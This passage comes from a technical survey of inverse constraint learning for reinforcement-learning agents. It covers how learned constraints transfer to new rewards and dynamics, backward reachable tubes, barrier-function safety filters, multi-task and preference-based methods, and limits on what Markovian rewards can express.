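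Their theorem gives the general condition for the penalty to fail. In the original environment, the penalty leaves the expert's action ahead of the forbidden one by some margin (0.5 in this example). The penalty fails if the new environment raises the forbidden action's value by more than that margin relative to the expert's, and also puts the forbidden action ahead of every other action. Here the forbidden action gained 4.9 and the expert's gained 1.6, so the relative gain was 3.3. A relative gain can come from new rewards, new transition probabilities or a change in what the agent does afterwards.

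Yue and colleagues found the same problem in four grids of 49 cells. They doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, respectively. Agents trained with the penalties from the original grids broke the constraints in the new ones. Agents trained with ICRL's cost functions had zero cost and earned about as much reward as the expert.

Multiplying the reward by 15 is a severe test for a penalty fitted to a reward of 1. In the half-cheetah task, however, the penalty failed to prevent violations when rewards rose by 10% and the robot's observations included some noise. It had prevented violations sooner than ICRL in the original task, but ICRL's cost function did better in the new one. That comparison used only three training runs.

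The penalty's main advantage is still that it should take less data to learn. The upper limits on the number of samples *n* are

$$n_{\text{penalty}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\kappa^2}\right),\qquad n_{\text{cost}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\kappa^2}\right).$$

*S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, and Õ omits logarithmic terms. The error κ is how far the estimated feasible set may be from the true one, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The two limits differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and about 11 at γ = 0.7, the value used in the grids.

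The limits also differ because they depend on σ. This term grows when another action earns almost as much reward as the expert's, because it is then harder to tell which actions need a cost.

### When a ban carries over

Under a hard constraint, any positive cost, however small, forbids an action. Yue and colleagues use this to prove that a learned ban on an action carries over to a new environment if the action would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both environments. If the expert is optimal and the estimates are accurate enough, ICRL will have given that action a positive cost, so the agent avoids it whatever the new rewards are.

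The guarantee does not cover rules that the expert had no reason to break in the original task. Suppose walkers must also keep off a second lawn beyond the gate, but crossing it would not have shortened any of the recorded walks. The learner assigns no penalty to crossing that lawn, so an agent with the learned constraint will walk across it if a new task makes it a shortcut.

A transferred constraint can also be safe but too strict. An agent that never did anything the expert had not done would break no rules, but it might be useless in a new task. Yue and colleagues therefore derive a limit on how much an agent loses by using the learned cost instead of the true one. The loss is small if the learned cost is accurate and works well with the new rewards under the old dynamics, and if the new dynamics are similar to the old ones.

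This result assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that the agent acts randomly enough to visit every permitted state. The upper limit on the loss also grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks, so the result is more useful for identifying what affects the loss than for estimating its size.

Soft constraints carry over less reliably, although a change in rewards alone does not always make them fail. In one of the 49-cell grids, Yue and colleagues set a budget of 0.015 and raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The penalty kept the agent within budget up to a reward of 1.4 but not from 1.6 onwards, while the cost function kept it within budget at every reward tested. A policy's total cost does not depend on the rewards, so a higher reward cannot offset extra violations.

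The total cost does depend on the dynamics. In another of their examples, visiting a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (leaving out the discount, which affects both figures equally). The expert does not randomise, so it never takes the route through the cell. Any cost above 0.8 would explain this, and the learner sets it at 0.85. In the new environment, the agent slips aside 10% of the time, so it enters the cell on 90% of attempts. The average learned cost is then 0.765, which is within the budget, so the agent takes the route even though the true average cost is 0.9.

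The learned cost fails here, as the 1.5-point penalty did, because the demonstrations set only a minimum and the learner chose a value just above it. For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues can guarantee safety only if the dynamics stay the same and the policies that were best in the old environment remain best in the new one.

### Reusing a penalty as a limit

Hugessen and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning a constraint through IRL does not make it less transferable. A user can impose the learned cost as a constraint, rather than keep it in the reward, and let the training program find a new multiplier for the new task.

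The paper reports no transfer experiment, but the two-route example shows how transfer would work. IRL has given the avoided state a cost of 1.5. With a budget of zero, training raises the multiplier λ until 1.5λ exceeds the 2-point gap between the routes, which requires λ above 1.33. If the gap grew to 8 points, λ would have to rise above 5.33, and the agent would still avoid the state.

The failures that Yue and colleagues found therefore come from keeping an old penalty fixed while the rewards or dynamics change. ICRL's cost function would fail the same way if somebody multiplied it by the old λ and subtracted the result from the new reward. For a hard constraint, only the set of actions with a positive cost needs to carry over, and either method can supply that.

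Turning a penalty into a ban can go wrong if the program has given small penalties to permitted actions. In the lawn example, IRL might give the detour a penalty of 0.1. As a penalty, this hardly matters, because the walker would seldom take the detour anyway. But under a budget of zero, it bans the detour. The improved version by Hugessen and colleagues pushes the penalties on the expert's steps towards zero, but it doesn't help with permitted steps the expert never took. The learner still needs a preference for few constraints, or a threshold below which a penalty counts as zero.

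Reusing a soft constraint requires its budget as well as its cost function. Suppose a walker crosses the lawn on a quarter of trips, and IRL infers a penalty of 2 per crossing. If the user treats this penalty as the cost but keeps the original budget of 0.25, the agent may cross on only one trip in eight. The right budget is 0.5, the walker's average cost per trip under the learned function, which the user can calculate from the demonstrations.

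Even the right budget may not suit a new task. If each trip now passes two lawns, the old recordings do not show whether the walker's budget applies per lawn, per trip or per week.

A learned constraint can also guide a different kind of agent. Zhang and colleagues turned their learned maze constraints into maps, gave the maps to a route planner and had a separate controller follow the routes. The agent spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with maps from the main earlier method. The controller caused some of these violations, because it cut across corners up to 6% of the time even with a perfect map. The mazes and the way the agent moved were the same as in training, so the test doesn't show whether the constraints work in a new environment.

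### States from which failure is inevitable

A learner can explain the demonstrations perfectly and still forbid more than the expert's actual rule does. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the agent has already broken the rule, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which it is too late to avoid breaking it, such as a fast car one metre from the tree. Writing ℱ for the failure set, the definition is

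$$\text{Tube}(\mathcal F)=\{s:\ \text{whatever the agent does, some disturbance can take it from } s \text{ into } \mathcal F\}.$$

A disturbance is an outside influence such as wind or a slippery road.

Their lemma shows that an expert who avoids the failure set and an expert who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. Entering the tube leads to failure, and the tube includes the failure set, so an expert who avoids one must also avoid the other. A learner therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which rule the expert had in mind.

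Their theorem explains why ICRL returns the larger set. The program first trains a policy with no constraint. Maximum-entropy agents take every available action with some probability, so this policy visits every state. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The program then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of visits apart, and the best classifier gives each state the score

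$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where ρ₀(*s*) and ρ<sub>E</sub>(*s*) are how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit state *s*. Outside the tube, both numbers are positive and the score is finite. Inside it, the expert's number is zero and the score is infinite. One round of training is therefore enough to mark exactly the tube as forbidden.

Similarly, Scobee and Sastry's program forbids any action that leads to a dead end, as well as the states on its list.

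The theorem assumes perfect training and an expert who visits every safe state, although demonstrations of many tasks can together provide that coverage. It also assumes that failure is certain from every state in the tube, but the tube is defined using the worst possible disturbance. Under milder disturbances, an expert might pass through some of these states safely, and the learned set would then be smaller than the tube.

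Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to drive past a circular obstacle. Both had a normal speed of 0.6. The more agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, so it could reverse at 0.9. The other could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at 0.1. Disturbances pushed the cars at up to 0.6 along each axis, which only the agile car could overcome. The agile car could also turn more than twice as fast.

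Qadri and colleagues trained experts for each car on about 200 combinations of start and goal, ran ICRL on the demonstrations, and separately calculated the true tube on a grid of 8 million states. The learned constraints resembled the tubes. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself, while the other car's tube extended well beyond it. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations rarely covered.

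The tube and the failure set are nearly the same for agents that can stop or turn almost at once, so the difference is easy to miss. A walker can stop at the edge of a lawn, so a learner that recovers the tube recovers the lawn. According to Qadri and colleagues, many earlier experiments used similarly agile systems, which gave the impression that ICRL always recovers the failure set.

### A constraint learned from better brakes

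The tube depends on what the demonstrator's vehicle can do, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another. A car travelling at speed *v* with braking deceleration *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. Suppose a learner watches the first car approach a wall and correctly learns its tube, which at 20 m/s includes every position within 25 metres of the wall.

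Suppose somebody uses this constraint as an alarm in the second car, which is 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The alarm stays silent because 40 is more than 25, but the car can no longer stop in time. Even if the driver immediately brakes as hard as possible, the alarm sounds only when the wall is 10 metres away. The car is then travelling at 12.6 m/s and needs 20 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

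A planner can use the same constraint safely if it has a model of how the second car brakes and checks the whole route in advance. This check would show that, from 40 metres away, even full braking leads into the forbidden set, so the planner would start braking at least 50 metres from the wall, the distance this car needs.

The braking example does not show the excess caution that Qadri and colleagues expect when a constraint passes from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. In their setting, the first vehicle's tube lies inside the second's. If the second vehicle is outside its own tube, it can always stay outside it, and therefore outside the smaller one. The smaller tube therefore rules out nothing that is safe for the second vehicle.

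A constraint learned from the car with weak brakes is stricter than the car with strong brakes needs. A learner that watches the first car learns to keep 50 metres away at 20 m/s, so the second car would have to avoid positions from which it could easily stop. In a narrow space, the larger forbidden set might leave no permitted route.

The alarm can still be falsely reassuring despite the guarantee by Yue and colleagues, because the guarantee covers only actions forbidden in both environments. Driving on at 20 m/s from 40 metres away is safe for the first car but fatal for the second, so the guarantee does not cover it.

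Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. The overlap still contains the failure set, because every tube does, but it excludes the parts that depend on a single vehicle. This works best when the vehicles differ in several ways, such as when one has strong brakes and another turns sharply. For the two cars approaching the wall, the overlap is the tube of the car with better brakes. They also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics, such as contact with an obstacle.

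Varied dynamics also help with learning rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier proofs that a reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so their program first cycles through the available dynamics and then chooses those most likely to reduce uncertainty. In their experiments, this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward.

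### From a learned constraint to a safety filter

The tube is useful when the vehicle stays the same, because a safety system has to act before failure becomes inevitable. Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai use the result by Qadri and colleagues for this purpose in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). A control barrier function *B* gives each state a number that is zero or more in a region where the system can remain safe. The filter lets an ordinary controller pursue its goal and changes its commands as little as possible while keeping

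$$\frac{dB}{dt}+\alpha(B)\ge 0 .$$

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. *B* may fall quickly while it is high but must fall more slowly as it nears zero. At zero it must not fall at all, so the system never leaves the safe region.

Engineers usually need to know the failure set to build such a function. Yang and Sibai start instead with safe demonstrations, the system's equations of motion and a controller designed to reach the goal without accounting for safety. Their program runs the controller with the current filter and trains a classifier to distinguish the states it visits from the expert's states. It repeats this until the classifier converges. It then runs the controller without a filter, uses the classifier to label the states as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network to represent *B*.

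The table compares this method with an earlier one that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a filter trained on the true labels. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | Edge of demonstrations | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
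| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned constraint worked almost as well as the true labels for the pendulum and the car. The quadrotor still crashed in about one in six runs, partly because the barrier function was trained only in the last round to save time. Without this shortcut, the crash rate fell to 9.3% and the success rate rose to 87.6%.

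The filters were also sensitive to the threshold separating safe scores from unsafe ones. Yang and Sibai set this threshold separately for each system, at values from 0.3 to 0.6. For the point robot, the classifier marked open ground far from the obstacle as forbidden because the demonstrations had stayed close to the obstacle.

These tests used the same system for learning and for filtering. The braking example shows what could happen if the two systems differed. For the car that brakes at 8 m/s², a suitable barrier function is the distance *d* to the wall minus the stopping distance, or *B* = *d* − *v*²/16. When *B* reaches zero, full braking keeps it there until the car stops. For the car that brakes at 4 m/s², *B* falls at a rate of *v*/2 even under full braking. Once *B* reaches zero, no command can satisfy the filter's condition, and the car hits the wall.

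## Which demonstrations narrow down the constraint?

A program that learns from a thousand recordings of the same walk to the gate may still wrongly conclude that the long detour is forbidden, and it may have no evidence about the second lawn beyond the gate.

Demonstrations of two new errands would narrow down the constraint more than another thousand walks to the gate. If a kiosk stands on the detour, one trip to buy a newspaper there shows that walkers are allowed to use the detour. If a bus stop lies on the far side of the second lawn, a walker who goes round that lawn spends extra time, which is evidence that crossing it is banned.

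Both inferences assume that the same rules apply on every errand. Under that assumption, Chou and colleagues combine evidence from several tasks, so a walk on one errand can show that some tiles that seemed possibly forbidden after another errand are allowed.

### One rule shared by many tasks

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Kim, Swamy and colleagues start from this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Their program receives demonstrations of several tasks and the reward for each. It trains a separate policy for each task but learns a single constraint for all of them by summing the three-level objective over the tasks. It considers only constraints that every expert obeyed.

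They wanted to avoid the overly strict constraints that a single task tends to produce, which forbid every state the expert did not visit.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. In each of ten tasks, it started at the top left or bottom left and had to reach a different cell in the right-hand column. Of the map's 100 cells, 36 were wall and 64 were open. Every version of the program found all 36 wall cells, but they differed in how many open cells they also marked as wall.

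| How the program learned the walls | Open cells marked as wall |
|---|---|
| From one task | 15 |
| From ten tasks separately, then averaged | 16 |
| From ten tasks separately, keeping the highest score for each cell | 33 |
| From ten tasks together | 0 |

The constraint learned from a single task wrongly banned seven of the ten goal cells. Averaging the constraints learned separately from each task did not help, because most of the ten experts had no reason to enter any given goal cell. If nine learners ban a cell that the tenth expert entered, the average still leans towards banning it. When the program learns from all the tasks together, one expert's visit is enough for it to allow the cell in every task.

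Ten tasks are far fewer than exact recovery requires in theory. Kim and colleagues prove that identifying an arbitrary cost function takes as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, which would be 400 with 100 cells and four moves. Each expert must also give up reward to obey the constraint, and no expert's behavior can be a mixture of the others'. The maze was presumably easier because the program only had to distinguish walls from open ground.

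They argue against aiming for exact recovery, because an agent only needs the constraint to be right in places where a task might give it reason to go. If future tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, a large enough sample guarantees good behaviour on average. The guarantee is loose, since by their formula it takes about 2,100 tasks to choose among 1,000 candidate constraints with 95% confidence and estimate each one's violations to within a tenth of the episode length. It also covers only the average, so an agent could still violate the constraint on an unusual task. However, someone who wants to read the constraint to find out what a group forbids does need it to be right in places that agents seldom go.

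The safety filters in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* use this multi-task method.

### When nobody knows what the experts wanted

Knowing the reward for every task is a strong requirement. We rarely know a driver's route, let alone how much they value speed or comfort. Lindner and colleagues learn constraints without knowing the rewards, assuming only that the demonstrations are safe.

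They describe each policy π by its feature counts **f**(π), such as the average number of steps on grass per trip. They assume that each cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights φ and an unknown budget ξ. Now suppose a new policy has feature counts that are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones, with weights *w*ᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Its cost is

$$\phi\cdot \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi\cdot \mathbf f(\pi_i)\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,\xi=\xi .$$

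Every demonstrated policy is within the budget, so any weighted average of them is too. This holds for any φ and ξ, so the program doesn't have to estimate them. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two features, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the demonstrated points.

Suppose the features are steps on the grass and steps on a cycle path. The true rules, which the program does not know, allow averages of at most 4 steps on the grass and 2 on the cycle path per trip. Three walkers provide demonstrations, and a new task calls for one of three other policies.

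| Policy | Grass | Cycle path | Inside the hull? | Within the true rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstration B | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstration C | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| New policy P | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| New policy Q | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| New policy R | 5 | 0 | No | No |

The hull is a triangle with corners A, B and C. P lies halfway between B and C, so the program accepts it. Q is just as safe, but the program rejects it because it lies outside the triangle. The demonstrations also fit a different rule, under which each step on the grass costs 1, each step on the cycle path costs 2 and the budget is 4. Under that rule, Q would cost 5 and be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is unavoidable, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of rewards and constraints fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy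 unsafe.

A fourth walker who took 4 steps on the grass and 2 on the cycle path would extend the hull to the full rectangle of safe policies, including Q. Without A, the hull would shrink to the line between B and C, and the program would even forbid staying off both surfaces, because it has no information that stepping on grass is what should be limited.

Lindner and colleagues show that there may be no single penalty that a program could learn for all the tasks. Suppose a walker may cross lawns on a quarter of trips, and that crossing saves 2 points on the way to the gate and 3 on the way to the bus stop. Crossing on a quarter of trips is optimal only if the penalty equals the saving, so the gate needs a penalty of exactly 2 and the bus stop a penalty of exactly 3. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each task its own multiplier.

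In simulated grids of 100 cells, the hull method always produced safe policies, while three ways of applying IRL did not. The hull method also stayed safe in two tests of driving a simulated car through a junction. In one, it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In the other, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. The IRL policies mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

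The method needed many demonstrations. The car earned high rewards only after about 200. With fewer, the search sometimes found no usable policy inside the hull, and the car fell back on standing still before the junction. With more features, the method needs even more demonstrations, because the safe region has more corners and the hull reaches a corner only if somebody demonstrates it. With ten features and ten constraints, the region may have on the order of 100,000 corners.

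With few or similar demonstrations, the hull method may do very badly on a new task. Kim and colleagues object more broadly that it makes an agent replay old behaviour. That is too strong, since a new policy only has to match an average of the old feature counts, and the car did drive straight on. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports that a convex hull did not suit the environments it tested, and fits a decision tree to the demonstrations instead. The tree method needs neither the expert's goal nor a simulator.

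### Splitting a learned reward in two

The hull method never works out what the experts wanted. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn the reward and the constraint together. Their program first uses IRL to learn a total reward that explains the demonstrations, and then splits it:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{residual}} .$$

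The task reward can depend only on features the researchers chose, such as the distance to the goal. Among these rewards, the program searches for the one whose policy is closest to the expert's. The constraint then accounts for any remaining difference between the two policies.

The choice of task features determines how the reward learned by IRL is split between the task and the constraint. Suppose IRL gives the path −4, the lawn −7 and the detour −6. If the task reward may depend only on effort, it accounts for −2 of the lawn's total, and the remaining −5 becomes a constraint on grass. If it may also depend on grass, it can account for all −7 from the same recordings, leaving no constraint. A preference that the researchers leave out of the task features, such as a liking for shade, would also end up in the constraint.

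With well-chosen features, the split worked. In one test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The program learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested on new objects and positions. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, a rate up to 72% higher than that of the next best method, Anwar and colleagues' classifier. Although the classifier was given the task reward, the constraint it learned still contained parts of the task. Jang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and it then carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far.

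They impose the residual as a limit on each step, set at the highest cost of any demonstrated step. They find a new multiplier for each new task instead of carrying the residual over as a fixed penalty. This avoids the failure that Yue and colleagues found when rewards changed but the old penalty stayed the same.

### Experts who follow different rules or want different things

Pooling demonstrations teaches the wrong constraint when the demonstrators are subject to different rules. If a gardener may cross the lawn but visitors may not, one recording of the gardener leads the learner to conclude that everyone may cross it. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* gives the example of lorries, which should leave more room than cars.

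The program receives unlabelled recordings from several types of expert and sorts them by type. It sorts whole trajectories because a lorry and a car may behave identically at any one moment. It estimates how often each type visits each state and takes each action, and assigns each trajectory to the type that makes it most probable. It then learns a constraint and a policy for each type, and repeats the sorting as the estimates improve.

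Qiao and colleagues tested it on two types of simulated robots with opposite limits on their position. The table gives the violation rate for each type, averaged over three training runs.

| Robot | One constraint for both types | One constraint for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker robot | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

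Sorting helped on every robot, although the swimmer and the walker still broke their limits often. The program also recovered after the researchers gave 20% of the trajectories the wrong type in the first round. In a preliminary test on the motorway, it distinguished cars that kept a 20-metre gap to the car ahead from those that kept a 40-metre gap, and the policies it trained mostly respected the right distance.

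This method assumes that all the experts share one reward and differ only in their constraints. Shah and colleagues instead assume that everyone obeys the same constraints but weighs the goals differently. Their program estimates the probability that each type of traveller made each trip. If a trip is four times as probable for a grass-lover as for a rock-lover, and the types are equally common, the trip counts 80% towards the grass-lovers' preferences. The program refits the preferences with these weights, adds any constraint that makes the whole set of trips sufficiently more probable, and repeats the cycle.

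On a grid of 25 cells, the learned constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' classifier. If every error is a wrongly marked cell, those figures correspond to fewer than one, about six and about nine wrong cells, respectively.

Separating the travellers into types seems to explain little of that lead. When Shah and colleagues made the program treat everyone as a single type, the share of forbidden cells it found fell only from 95.5% to 93.5%, and its mean squared error rose from 0.023 to 0.027. More of the lead probably comes from learning the preferences instead of assuming a fixed reward. The user must also specify the number of types.

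The two assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions from the same recordings. Suppose half the walkers keep off the grass and half cross it. Qiao and colleagues' method would infer that a ban applies to half of them, while Shah and colleagues' method would infer that half of them dislike grass. Someone who knows which walkers are visitors and which are gardeners can tell which explanation is right more easily than either method can.

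### Comparisons, interventions and labelled violations

Demonstrations show only what experts chose. People can also compare options they would never choose, which is an easy way to tell a ban from a dislike. For example, a researcher could ask the walker to compare crossing the lawn with a very long route worth −20. A walker with a 10-point dislike of grass values crossing at −12 and should prefer it, while one who regards the lawn as off limits should prefer the long route.

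Preference-learning programs commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring route A to route B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} .$$

Under this model, a walker with the 10-point dislike would choose the long route only once in about 3,000 answers. One such answer therefore favours a ban by about 3,000 to 1, whereas about 10,000 recorded walks by the path would give odds of only 20 to 1. The answer does not rule out a dislike of more than 18 points, but a comparison with an even longer route could. (People do not always act as they say they would, so the real evidence is weaker than the model implies.)

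*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) makes comparisons easier to collect by having a person sort recordings into groups such as good, bad and very bad. The program treats every recording in a better group as preferable to every recording in a worse one, so sorting 100 good and 100 bad recordings yields 10,000 comparisons. The person can also state how much better one group is than another, so that the program learns that hitting a pedestrian is much worse than brushing against a branch.

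They tested this on a half-cheetah robot that incurred a penalty beyond position 8. Their estimate of the limit had a mean squared error of 0.073, compared with 69.74 for Gaurav and colleagues' method, which learns only from demonstrations and placed the limit near the robot's starting point. Learning took 55 minutes instead of almost six hours, because the program did not have to train a new policy for every constraint it considered. Their method had labelled examples of bad behaviour that the older one lacked, so the gap reflects better data as well as a better algorithm. Their model represents every constraint as a finite penalty, so even a perfect fit would not show that a rule is absolute.

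A supervisor gives a more direct signal by intervening to stop an agent that is doing something unacceptable. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes earlier work in which human supervisors overrode unsafe actions, and one program used human interaction to train a detector of unsafe states.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a stop signal shows what is wrong but not what to do instead. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A program that only tried to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. How much the signal narrows the options depends on which actions the supervisor stops. Only one policy remains if the supervisor stops every action except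 the best one, but a great many remain if only a single bad action is stopped.

A supervisor who stops only violations is more useful for learning a constraint than a stricter one who also stops every clumsy move. When both kinds of move lead to a stop, the program can't distinguish forbidden moves from merely inefficient ones. Stopping only violations gives clear evidence about the constraint, although it doesn't show how to do the task well.

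Recordings that a person has labelled as violations have a similar advantage, because they are evidence even if breaking the rule would have gained nothing. A label on a whole recording does not show which part broke the rule, so it helps to pair the recording with a permitted one that differs only in one short stretch. Zhang and colleagues warn that real violations can be difficult or unsafe to collect, so a simulator is often the better place to produce them. Some methods may need only a few violations, since *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* reports that its decision trees work well with few negative examples.

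### What to vary when collecting data

The goal is the most useful thing to vary. Each new errand gives people a reason to break the rule in a different place and takes them across ground that a program might otherwise mark as forbidden. Repeating one errand does little of either. If there are several limits, it helps if some errands bring people close to more than one at once, like the walker who took 4 steps on the grass and 2 on the cycle path. Otherwise a cautious program will let people use more of one allowance only if they use less of the other.

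Recording people with different tastes also helps, as long as they follow the same rule. The collector should note each person's goal and role, because a program that has to infer them may treat a dislike as a ban or a gardener's exemption as general permission. If the constraint is meant for other vehicles, the demonstrations should come from vehicles that brake and turn differently, so that the program does not learn one vehicle's stopping distance as part of the rule.

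The demonstrations will still not reveal rules that people would gain nothing by breaking on any errand, such as the rule against burning down the gate. The collector has to ask people about those rules or supply a labelled example of someone breaking them.

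## Can learned constraints capture rules about order and history?

Under a workshop rule such as "do not take the tool unless you have asked", whether an agent may take the tool depends on what it did earlier. But most constraint learners use only the current state and action. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, say their method learns "arbitrary Markovian constraints".

Suppose an agent is at a bench, where its two actions are "ask" and "take", and the state records only that it is at the bench. Getting the tool earns 10 points and asking loses 1 point for effort, so taking the tool straight away earns 10 and asking first earns 9. The experts always ask first. In the table, *x* and *y* are any costs a learner might choose.

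| Situation | Action | Cost without memory | Cost with one remembered bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bench, has not asked | Take | *x* | 1 |
| At the bench, has asked | Take | *x* | 0 |
| At the bench, either way | Ask | *y* | 0 |

Without memory, the permitted taking and the forbidden one are the same state-action pair, so they have the same cost. A budget doesn't help either. Costs cannot be negative, so asking and then taking costs *x* + *y*, which is at least as much as taking alone. Any budget that allows the polite run therefore allows the rude one. (Negative costs would let asking earn a credit for taking to spend, but without discounting an agent could then take first and ask afterwards.)

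Scobee and Sastry's program could not ban taking the tool, because every demonstration includes it. If experts can get the tool only by asking first or by taking it without asking, the maximum-entropy model predicts that they will ask first 27% of the time. The probability that ten experts in a row ask first is then about two in a million, and no available ban raises it. A poor fit that no ban can improve is a useful warning that the state may be missing information.

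If the state also includes a bit that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent asks, an ordinary ban on taking the tool while the bit is 0 explains all ten demonstrations. The agent's policy needs the bit too, because an agent that knows only that it is at the bench can always ask, always take or choose at random, but it can't reliably ask once and then take.

The same bit would let a reward function express the rule, since any penalty above 1 point for taking the tool while the bit is 0 makes asking first the better choice. Learning the rule therefore requires this memory but not a constraint, so an IRL program with the bit can learn it and an ICRL program without the bit cannot. Constraints still matter for transfer, because a ban holds when the rewards change and a fixed penalty may not.

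### What Markovian rewards cannot express

Without the bit, no choice of values for asking and taking makes "ask, then take" the single best run. Suppose the agent makes two choices at the bench, and asking is worth *a* and taking is worth *t* each time. With a discount factor γ, "ask, then take" is worth *a* + γ*t*. Asking twice is worth more if *a* is larger than *t*, and taking twice is worth more if *t* is larger. If they are equal, all four possible runs tie.

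In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more general results for environments with finitely many states. They describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of fixed-length trajectories. For each type of description, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markovian reward that works. For a set of acceptable policies, a reward works if every acceptable policy earns the same total reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

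In one example, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must then always move that way. The state is the agent's position, and no reward makes the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, better than all the others.

Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. No reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal. If the states are two rooms that the agent visits once each, whatever it does, the acceptable policies are A then B, and B then A. Their combined reward equals that of the two unacceptable policies, A then A and B then B. So if the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones must tie with them.

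Constraints can pick out the acceptable policies here, which a single reward can't do. One cost function assigns 1 to each use of A, another assigns 1 to each use of B, and each has a budget of 1. The two acceptable policies are then the only deterministic ones that stay within both budgets. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves a related general result, that several Markovian rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. No collection of costs can express the tool rule, though, because asking first can never lower any of the totals.

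*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the theorem by Abel and colleagues concerns rewards that are Markovian in the same states as the environment. The theorem therefore does not show that rewards cannot express rules about history. Some of the counterexamples are also unimportant in practice. For example, no reward can rank one policy above another if they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches.

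Tasks that no reward can express are still common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became more different. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or shows that none exists.

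Skalse and Abate prove a different limit, that no Markovian reward can reproduce a constraint's ranking of all policies. This result follows from a broader theorem: if one reward can replace several objectives, a weighted sum of those objectives can too. The theorem applies whatever the states record, so adding memory does not remove this limit.

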